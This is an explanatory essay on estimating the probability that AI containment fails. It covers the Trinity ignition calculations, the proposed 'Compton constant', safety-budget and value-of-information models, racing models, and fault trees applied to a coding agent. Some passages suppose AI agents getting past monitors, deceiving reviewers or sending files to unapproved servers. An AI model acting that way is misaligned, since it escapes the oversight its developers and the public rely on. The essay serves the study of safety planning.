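# Estimating the Odds of AI Containment Failure and Using Them to Plan Safety Work

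## What containment failure is and why developers are asked for its odds

Containment is the set of technical barriers and oversight that keep an AI system from acting outside limits its developer has set. A company might run a new model on an isolated computer with no internet access, give it only a few files, use software to monitor every command it issues, and keep a person on hand to stop it. Containment matters most when a developer suspects misalignment, which is a system's tendency to pursue aims or use means the developer did not intend. Good containment should keep even a misaligned system within its limits.

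A fire in a living-room hearth has the same parts. The grate, the screen and the person sitting nearby are the containment. If an ember jumps the screen and lands on the rug, containment has failed, even if somebody stamps it out before it does any damage. If the fire spreads and nobody can put it out before the house burns down, the household has lost control.

A containment failure is any event in which an AI system acts outside its limits, whether or not serious harm follows. Loss of control is a containment failure that people cannot reverse. If an AI agent gets into a server it has no permission to use and its operators shut it off an hour later, that is a containment failure but not a loss of control. It would be a loss of control if the operators could no longer shut the agent off or undo what it had done.

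Anyone who asks for "the odds" has to say which of these events they mean. Small failures can happen often enough to count. But nobody has built a superintelligent AI, a system that outdoes humans at every kind of thinking, so the probability of losing control of one can't be a measure of how often that has happened.

### Frequency and degree of belief

In one interpretation, a probability is a long-run frequency. Suppose a team runs an agent 10,000 times in a test environment and the agent goes outside its limits in 3 of those runs. The observed frequency is 0.03% per run, and anyone who doubts the figure can check it with another 10,000 runs.

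On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 20% chance of winning next month's election. That election will happen only once, so the figure expresses her confidence rather than a count of outcomes. By giving it, she commits to treating odds of four to one against as a fair bet. Another person can look at the same evidence and say 35% without having made a mistake in arithmetic. Such estimates can still be checked, but only across many predictions. About a fifth of the events she gives a 20% chance should happen.

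Whether a probability is read as a frequency or a degree of belief depends on whether there have been trials, not on whether the event has happened. If the agent stays within its limits in all 10,000 runs, the frequency reading still applies, and the runs are good evidence that the failure rate is low in conditions like those of the test, though they cannot show that it is zero.

Natural events sometimes provide evidence about the odds of a catastrophe nobody has seen. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up a new particle collider around 2000, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. But cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and the Moon is still there. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reviews the upper bounds that one group of physicists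 derived from this fact for the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. Even with billions of years of data, the bounds ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, a factor of 500,000, depending on how cautious the group's assumptions were about what happens in the natural collisions.

Developers cannot calculate a failure rate for the first superintelligent AI because there is no series of similar systems run under similar conditions. Any probability that people will lose control of it is therefore a degree of belief. Frequencies can inform that belief, such as the rate at which today's systems evade today's monitors, but somebody has to judge how relevant those rates are to a more capable system.

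### What the physicists calculated before and after Trinity

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called on AI companies to produce such a probability anyway. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) presented the appeal as a request to repeat the safety calculations behind Trinity, the first nuclear test, which the United States carried out in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Much of the appeal's force comes from that precedent.

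According to *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the worry arose at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, three years before the test, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would set off a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei react, the burning might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton took the possibility seriously enough to count it among the main arguments for giving the group a separate place to work.

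Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away. He told the science journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Emil Konopinski then did much more careful calculations at Los Alamos. The version people usually cite is a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test.

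Burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. The main loss is radiation, which electrons give off at these temperatures and which escapes because air is transparent to it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the rates of gain and loss across a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. The fire spreads if this factor is below 1. If a region gains 100 units of energy while it loses 300 (made-up numbers), the safety factor is 3 and the region cools.

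They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately erred on the side of danger by assuming a reaction at every collision. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably thin at the top of the range, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much. At such sizes, Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton, would transfer still more energy to light.

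To turn a safety factor of 3 into a probability, someone would have to estimate how wrong the calculation might be, and then how likely an error is that is big enough to push the true ratio below 1. The three men did not attempt this, but they did write that burning might conceivably spread in some more complicated way they had not analyzed, and that the complexity of the argument made further work highly desirable. Kent searched the report for a risk estimate and found neither one nor any result from which a reader could derive one.

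### Compton's figure

The famous number comes from a 1959 feature in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have refused to go on with the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth at "more than approximately three in one million". She reports that the calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued.

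Buck's passage therefore contains a limit of three in a million and a result just under it. Later writers have mostly treated the two as one figure, and some have changed the number.

| Account | Figure | Compared with Buck's |
|---|---|---|
| Buck, as Inside Science quotes her | limit of about 3 in 1,000,000, result slightly less | – |
| Horgan and The Guardian | slightly less than 1 in 3,000,000 | about nine times smaller |
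| Tegmark's 2025 paper | less than 3 in 100,000 | ten times larger |

In the middle row, "three in one million" has become "one in three million". The Guardian's sentence is almost identical to one Horgan wrote some ten years earlier, so the newspaper probably copied the mistake from him. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025, with Tegmark as senior author), in the last row, gives the figure as 3×10⁻⁵ without citing a source. The exponent looks off by one. Kent and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* both give three in a million, which Buck's text supports.

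Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal, which is only partly fair. Buck did publish the account, and Kent, who knew of no attempt by Compton to correct it, infers that Compton probably said what she reported. But nobody has found a calculation that could have produced the figure, even when it is quoted correctly. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations, let alone Konopinski's better ones. In a 1976 letter quoted by Inside Science, Bethe wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large.

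Bethe was perhaps a little more certain than the 1946 report warrants, since the report calls for further work, but the documents support him on the main point. The physicists who cleared the way for Trinity relied on an energy balance with a margin. The probability appeared in a magazine fourteen years later and came from a man who had not done the calculation.

### Tegmark's appeal

Tegmark's request makes sense even without the anecdote, because regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits on risk. Engels and colleagues cite American limits on fatal accidents per hour of flight and on reactor-core damage per year, and note that nothing similar exists for AI. Their paper proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. It also offers a first attempt at a method for estimating it, by modeling how often a weaker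 AI system succeeds in overseeing a stronger one.

Existing estimates hardly overlap. Engels and colleagues list Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as seeing loss of control as the default outcome. They list Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as putting the odds at 10 to 20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as considering them negligible. Tegmark, a co-author, told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper does not present that figure as its estimate of the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues tested their model on simple games between language models and wrote that a useful estimate would need more realistic settings.

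Tegmark wants the companies to do this work themselves. "They have to calculate the percentage," he told The Guardian, adding that it was not enough for a company to feel good about its system. He also said that if several companies calculated the constant and reached a consensus, their agreement would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

That prediction has two steps, and the Trinity story bears on both. First, the companies have to agree. Bethe could persuade Teller and Oppenheimer quickly because all three accepted the same nuclear physics. Bethe argued that existing nuclear theory was enough to examine the danger, in a postwar article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. Nobody has an equally well-established theory of what a superintelligent AI would do to its barriers. Two honest teams could put different assumptions into the same model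 and get very different results, as the collider physicists did within a single paper. The companies also have a stake in the answer. Looking back at the collider debate, Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiments to take part, and wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone did the calculations.

People also have to act on the number, and the little history available is discouraging. In 1959, *The American Weekly* reported that Compton, a senior scientist, had accepted a chance of nearly three in a million of ending life on Earth. Kent notes that no controversy followed. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, which prompted an official review even though the figure had no calculation behind it. According to Inside Science, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory responded to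 a government request to reassess the danger and dismissed it. A figure that rival companies had calculated and jointly signed would carry more weight than Compton's, but how much more is a guess.

Apart from the political argument, a team that knows how likely its containment is to fail may also make better decisions about how much of its budget to spend on safety and whether to go ahead at all. This narrower claim can be tested without waiting for governments. In Buck's account, Compton used an estimate this way, with a limit in mind above which he would have stopped. But in Bethe's account, the estimate didn't affect the decision because the physicists already had a margin they trusted. The claim holds only if an estimate of the odds leads a team to better decisions than it would have made knowing only how its barriers work and how they performed in tests.

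## How the odds bear on the safety budget

The most obvious decision that an estimate of the odds could improve is the size of a team's safety budget. Let s be the amount the team spends on containment, p(s) the probability of failure after that spending, and L the loss if containment fails. The team then wants the s that makes

s + p(s)L

as small as possible. The first term is money the team is certain to spend. The second is the expected loss, which is the size of the loss times its probability. Spending more raises the first term and lowers the second.

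### How much to spend

To get a budget out of this, the team has to assume something about how spending lowers the probability. A simple assumption is that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains:

p(s) = p0·exp(−ks)

Here p0 is the probability of failure before any of this spending, and k measures how well the spending works. If spending is measured in millions of dollars and k is 0.1, then $7 million roughly halves the probability and another $7 million halves it again.

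An extra dollar is worth spending as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. At spending level s, it cuts the expected loss by k·p0·L·exp(−ks) dollars. That amount shrinks as s grows, and the team should stop when it reaches 1, which happens at

s* = ln(k·p0·L)/k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k·p0·L is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the best budget is zero.

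Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion, so that L is 1,000, and k is 0.1.

| Starting probability p0 | Best budget | Probability after spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | $23 million | 0.01 |
| 1 | $46 million | 0.01 |

The budget ranges from nothing to $46 million depending on the starting odds, p0. But it grows slowly, by $23 million for each tenfold increase in p0, so a team that knows its odds only to within a factor of two can still set a sensible budget. The last column is the same in every row because the team keeps spending until the remaining probability is 1/(kL), whatever the starting odds.

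The effect of spending, k, matters just as much as the starting odds. With p0 held at 0.1, the best budget is zero at k = 0.01 because the safeguards work so poorly. It rises to about $37 million at k = 0.027, then falls to $23 million at k = 0.1 and to less than $5 million at k = 1, where a little money removes nearly all the risk. Even a team that knew its starting odds exactly would need to estimate k to know where its budget should fall between zero and $37 million.

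The peak of $37 million is 37% of the expected loss of $100 million, a percentage well known in computer security. In 2002, the economists Gordon and Loeb proposed a similar model for companies protecting their data. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains, they showed that for two broad classes of p(s) the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Other researchers have since constructed cases in which the best budget exceeds that share. Gordon and Loeb also found that companies should not always spend the most on their most vulnerable data, because protecting moderately vulnerable data may do more good per dollar.

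*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents and recommends spending no more than about a third of the expected harm on controlling their actions. That is a reasonable ceiling if the expected harm includes harm to outsiders. It would be a poor target, because the best budget can be much smaller. At k = 1 in the example above, it is under 5% of the expected loss.

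*Investing in Cybersecurity* states that no fixed procedure exists for finding k, but a team that can measure a failure rate can estimate k by measuring the rate with and without a safeguard. Suppose a $10 million monitoring system cuts the rate at which an agent gets past its limits in tests from 4% to 1.5%. Then k is ln(4/1.5)/10, or about 0.1 per million dollars. Because the calculation uses only the ratio of the two rates, the result is the same even if the tests exaggerate both by a factor of three. A team may therefore learn how well its safeguards work from tests that are too artificial to give the true odds.

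### When the odds are worth knowing

Estimating the odds also costs money. In decision theory, the standard way to work out how much to spend on it is to calculate the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the team learns an uncertain quantity first.

Suppose a team believes its containment has either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of failing and considers the two equally likely. A failure would cost $1 billion. The team can spend $20 million on a program that halves the chance of failure.

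If the true figure is 10%, the program avoids $50 million of expected loss, for a net gain of $30 million. If it is 0.1%, the program avoids only $0.5 million, and the team loses $19.5 million. A team that buys the program without knowing the figure gains $5.25 million on average, while one that learns it first, and buys only if it is 10%, gains $15 million on average. Knowing the figure is therefore worth the difference, $9.75 million, and a study that costs more than that is not worth buying.

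Real studies are also sometimes wrong. If a study identifies the right figure four times out of five, the team would buy after a worrying result and hold off after a reassuring one, and the study would be worth about $4.8 million. If the study is right only three times out of five, it is worth nothing, because buying would still be slightly better than holding off even after a reassuring result, so the team would buy whatever the study found.

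If the loss rises to $1 trillion (L = 1,000,000), the program avoids $50 billion of expected loss in the bad case and $500 million in the good one. Both are far more than its price, so the team buys it either way, and knowing which case holds has no value for this choice. This weakens the argument for estimating the odds of the worst disasters, because the larger the loss, the more often an inexpensive safeguard is worth buying at any odds the team considers possible.

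Knowing the odds could still change more expensive choices. Suppose the same team has bought the program and could also halve the remaining probability by delaying its launch, at a cost of $5 billion. The delay saves $25 billion of expected loss in the bad case, but only $250 million in the good case. Knowing which case holds is now worth about $2.4 billion, because half the time it spares the team a delay that costs more than it saves.

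How long it is worth delaying superintelligence depends partly on what people lose by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who gives less weight to the benefits for people alive today would wait longer at the same odds.

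The odds could also help a team choose which safeguard to fund, but only if the team breaks them down by cause. A 10% chance of failure calls for different safeguards depending on whether it comes mostly from agents getting out through the network or mostly from agents deceiving a human reviewer.

### What Jones's model implies for a whole society

The most developed attempt to put numbers into this kind of calculation is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He asks what share of its income a society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

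Jones uses the same exponential curve as above, except that some of the risk remains however much people spend. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives once, ten years from now. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations.

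Under those assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. The spending is so high because each life is valued at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower value and best spending | Higher value and best spending |
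|---|---|---|
| Starting risk (baseline 1%) | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% of GDP |
| Removable share of the risk (baseline 50%) | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (baseline 50%) | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Years until the risk arrives (baseline 10) | 5 years: 16.9% | 20 years: 10.2% |

In the third row, the best budget is lower when spending is either less or more effective than in the baseline. The best budget also rose and then fell in the simple model as k varied.

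Published estimates of the risk disagree widely, and the other inputs are no better known, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk, for instance, could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly those with a low risk and ineffective spending. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, but the best budget was still zero in about 13% of the runs.

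According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), work of this kind assumes that misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Jones partly allows for the possibility that it wouldn't by including risks close to zero. His ranges for how well spending works are harder to defend. The exact percentages depend on them, but they are round numbers, and nobody has evidence on what a year's GDP would buy in AI safety. Still, his calculation establishes that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify very large sums at a risk of 1%, well below the 5 to 10% median in a survey of AI researchers that he cites. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion for catastrophes in general, without relying on the interests of distant future generations.

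### The returns to safety research

Much of an AI developer's safety budget is computing power, or compute, which the developer could also use to build stronger models or serve paying customers. Gan (2026) models this three-way split in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starting with half the compute going to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. For comparison, Gan notes that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

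Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns it by studying models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator in the model limits how much service customers can lose, and the lab moves compute from customers to safety within that limit, mostly early on. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, this lowers it to 51%, a drop of 24 percentage points. If it starts at 25%, the same loss of service lowers it to 14%, a drop of 11 points. The starting odds don't affect the answer to Gan's main question, which is whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. Lower odds reduce the benefit of taking compute from either source by the same proportion,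 so the better choice stays the same. People who disagree about whether the risk is 25% or 75% could therefore still agree on where the compute should come from. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes all of these results as conditional on such judgments.

Gan also finds that a regulator who fixes the shares before learning how safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. This is compatible with the importance of k in the simple spending model, where k determines how much to sacrifice for safety. Gan's regulator has already decided how much service customers may lose and only has to choose how to divide that loss.

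*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) finds a case in which the returns to safety research matter more than the size of its budget. The paper models AI systems that speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. A fixed share of this automated labor goes to oversight (alignment, control and monitoring), and the rest goes to capability. Each field has its own returns to labor, and new ideas become harder to find as the field advances. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives an exponent that describes how strongly the field can grow.

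Li and colleagues use an illustrative exponent of 0.39 for capability. If the exponent for oversight is lower, say 0.2, oversight falls further behind as capability takes off, whether it gets 10% of the labor or 90%. If the exponent for oversight is higher than 0.39, oversight eventually pulls ahead at either share. The share affects the long-run outcome only if the two exponents are exactly equal. Li and colleagues also give an example in which almost all the labor eventually moves to oversight and capability never takes off, but oversight still falls behind because its problems get harder too quickly.

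Li and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding from this that safety budgets are pointless. The share spent on safety still affects how long people have to intervene and when a system crosses a dangerous level of capability, and that timing matters more than a limit at infinity to a team that has to decide this year. Li and colleagues ask researchers to measure the returns to oversight research and how fast its problems get harder, alongside its budget. Their model depends on a runaway feedback loop that may not exist, but the request is sound without one. The simple model and Jones's model both lack a measure of the returns to oversight research.

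### Losses that fall on other people

Jones asks what a whole society should spend. A company has a narrower interest, because much of the loss from a serious failure would fall on people outside it. Jones writes that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who had no say in the decision.

In the earlier example, p0 and k are both 0.1 and the total loss is $1 billion. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that loss, it puts $100 million into the formula instead of $1 billion, finds that k·p0·L is 1, and spends nothing. The probability of failure stays at 10%. If the developer had counted the whole loss, it would have spent $23 million and reduced the probability to 1%. Making it pay for more of the damage would change its spending, but a better estimate of the odds would not, because it has the odds exactly right in both cases.

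Markets can shift some of the cost back to the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which companies build products on an AI model and bear costs when it proves unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, which gives its developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally strengthens that incentive. Audits and fines increase the investment further without costing the regulator extra money, though they cut profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits but need public money. However, customers will pay only to avoid harm they expect to suffer themselves, and a loss of control would also harm many others.

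### Racing

Competition can lead developers to accept high risks even when a disaster would harm them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the team's safety level, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk.

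Armstrong and colleagues measure rivalry as "enmity", which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Under each of three assumptions about what the teams know of each other's capability, Armstrong and colleagues solve for the safety levels at which no team would do better by changing only its own. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

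| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

At both levels of enmity, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and two teams that know they are close both neglect safety. Making every team's capability public is slightly more dangerous than letting each team know only its own when enmity is 1, but slightly safer when it is 0.5. A leader that can see how far ahead it is has room to be careful, and it needs less of a lead to do so when enmity is lower.

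*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models a race in which even a team with a clear lead may lose. If small leads don't decide the race, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. The warning about information therefore applies mainly to close races in which the slightest lead wins.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams are uncertain only about capability and know the odds of disaster for each choice. Two bitter rivals who know nothing about each other's capability knowingly accept a 25% risk of disaster. If real developers behave this way, giving them a better estimate of the odds won't be enough to stop them from taking such risks.

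An experiment suggests the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race for at least five rounds. An unsafe move took a player one and a half steps forward, compared with one step for a safe move, and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

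Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe move about as often as those who faced 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution at the higher risk. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after an opponent had just done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers found these last two patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need another test. Players in a short game may treat a 90% risk more lightly than a company's board would.

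Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find conditions under which the odds of disaster do restrain competitors. They model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate hazard levels, the firms might do either, depending on what each expects of the other. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted the losses to society.

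An estimate could matter a great deal in that middle range if both firms believed it and it put the hazard above the level at which racing is worthwhile. But each firm also has to know that the other has slowed down. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and show why enforcement matters. In their model, firms that can see each other stop will stop in time. If firms learn too slowly whether the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes, although each would have stopped had it known that the other would too.

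### Does a low estimate invite complacency?

Some people worry that a low estimate of the odds, such as 1%, may lead a board to decide that the problem is under control and cut the safety budget.

The spending model shows how that could go wrong. A team that starts with odds of 10% spends $23 million and brings them down to 1%. Suppose a new manager then enters 1% into the formula as the starting odds and gets a budget of zero. The manager cancels the safeguards, and the odds go back to 10%. The 1% estimate was correct, but only with the safeguards in place. A team can prevent this mistake by always reporting the odds with and without safeguards together.

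A low estimate may also be wrong, and in this model guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. If the true starting probability is 0.1, the best budget leads to a total cost of $33 million, including both spending and the remaining expected loss. A team that believes the probability is 0.01 spends nothing and faces an expected loss of $100 million, which is $67 million more than the best total. A team that believes it is 1 spends $46 million and has a total cost of $47 million, which is $14 million more than the best total.

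The remedy is to use the whole range of plausible values in the calculation. If a team considers 0.01, 0.1 and 1 equally likely, it should put their average, 0.37, into the formula, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. This gives a budget of $36 million, compared with $23 million for the middle value, 0.1. A small chance that failure is very likely therefore raises the budget, even if the most likely figure is low.

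A team that refuses to estimate the odds still implies an estimate by choosing a budget. If it spends $23 million when k is 0.1 and L is 1,000, it is acting as though the starting odds were 10%. Writing that estimate down gives other people a chance to object. A team can avoid weighing costs against benefits by setting a risk threshold, a probability of harm above which an activity may not proceed, but it still needs an estimate to compare with the threshold.

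These replies work for a team that sets its budget without regard to competitors. In a race, a low estimate can do harm even when it is correct and everyone understands it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pausing, both firms race when the hazard is low, and they may go on racing indefinitely. Over fifty years, even a hazard of 1% a year adds up to a probability of about 40%.

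## Defining the failure and breaking it into steps

A probability of containment failure means little unless it specifies the event and the time period. "There is a 5% chance that the AI gets out of control" could cover one test or a product's whole life, and "out of control" could mean a stray network request or a system that nobody can switch off. Two people could agree on the 5% while picturing different events, and without a shared definition, no later outcome would show whether either was right.

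### An event that people can count

A usable definition settles five things: the system, the boundary it must not cross, how serious a crossing has to be to count, whether people can reverse it, and the exposure unit. The exposure unit is the amount of activity that the probability refers to, such as one run, one model or one year of operation. For a coding agent that a company uses on its own software, the definition might be:

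> During one year of internal use, the coding agent sends at least one file to a server that the security team has not approved. The event counts even if staff stop the agent and undo the damage.

To get the odds of a loss of control, the team would count only the events that staff can neither stop nor undo.

The probability of failure depends on the unit of exposure, and a probability that is tiny per run can be large over many runs. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per run has a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million runs, if the runs are independent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US aviation rule under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. At a rate of once per billion hours, one aircraft flying continuously would average one such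 failure about every 114,000 years, and a fleet with 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times would average one about every 11 years.

California and the European Union already require some AI developers to assess the risk of loss of control. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out that neither has defined the term fully enough for consistent oversight, and that researchers use it for anything from a temporary deviation to a permanent loss of human oversight. For a company's internal use of AI, they define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. This definition names the system and the boundary, and usefully adds a deadline. To estimate a probability, a team would still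 have to define "reliably" and "serious" and specify a time period.

### Fault trees and event trees

Once a team has defined the failure, it can break the event into steps that are easier to estimate than the whole. A fault tree starts from the failure and works back to its causes, which are joined by gates. At an AND gate, all the causes below must occur, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the probabilities roughly add if they are small.

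An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as an agent's attempt to reach a forbidden server, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works.

Suppose the coding agent tries to send a file to an unapproved server 100 times a year. Access controls should block the connection. If they don't, a monitor should cut it off before the file leaves. Each safeguard fails on 1 attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 attempt in 10,000, or an average of one containment failure per century.

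Now suppose both safeguards rely on the same list of approved servers, and on 1 attempt in 1,000 the target is on that list by mistake. The access controls let the file through and the monitor raises no alarm. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Each safeguard still fails on 1 attempt in 100 overall, and errors in the list cause a tenth of those failures. But the two safeguards fail together on about 1 attempt in 900.

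| What happens to the attempt | Times a year, independent failures | Times a year, shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls block it | 99 | 99 |
| Access controls fail, but the monitor stops it | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Both fail and the file leaves | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The rate of containment failure has risen elevenfold, from once in 100 years to about once in nine years. A team that tested each safeguard separately would have measured the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

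Adding more safeguards may not help much. A third safeguard that also failed 1% of the time would make containment failures 100 times rarer if all three were independent. If it used the same list, it would reduce failures by only about 7%.

Drawing the example as a fault tree reveals the problem before anyone has estimated a number, because "the list is wrong" appears under both safeguards. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the failure. Once the agent has made an attempt, the example has two such sets. One is a fault in the access controls together with a separate fault in the monitor, and the other is a single wrong entry in the list.

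### What nuclear regulators learned

Nuclear engineers also had to judge the odds of a disaster that had never happened. At first they mostly avoided numbers. Designers considered a set of credible accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe, and added safety features to deal with each one.

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes early, unsuccessful attempts to calculate the odds of a nuclear reactor disaster. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric proposed combining the probabilities of the small malfunctions that could lead to one, but by 1964 the company's staff admitted they had failed to build a working model. In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for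 an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The commission attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again with fault trees, which engineers had recently used in the Minuteman missile program. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who met with him, was persuaded by the plan but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet. More than 50 people worked on the study for three years. They examined two reactors, mapped the sequences of events that could damage the core, and estimated each sequence's probability, the radiation it would release, and the resulting harm to the public. The main analysis covered only accidents that began inside a plant running at full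 power.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Its executive summary compared reactor accidents with hurricanes, earthquakes and plane crashes, which made reactors look very safe. The accompanying press release put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

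After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they could not tell whether the study's probability of a core meltdown was too high or too low, but were certain that its stated range of error was too narrow. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures. They also noted that nobody can prove a fault tree complete, so an analyst can only give good reasons to think that whatever is missing contributes little.

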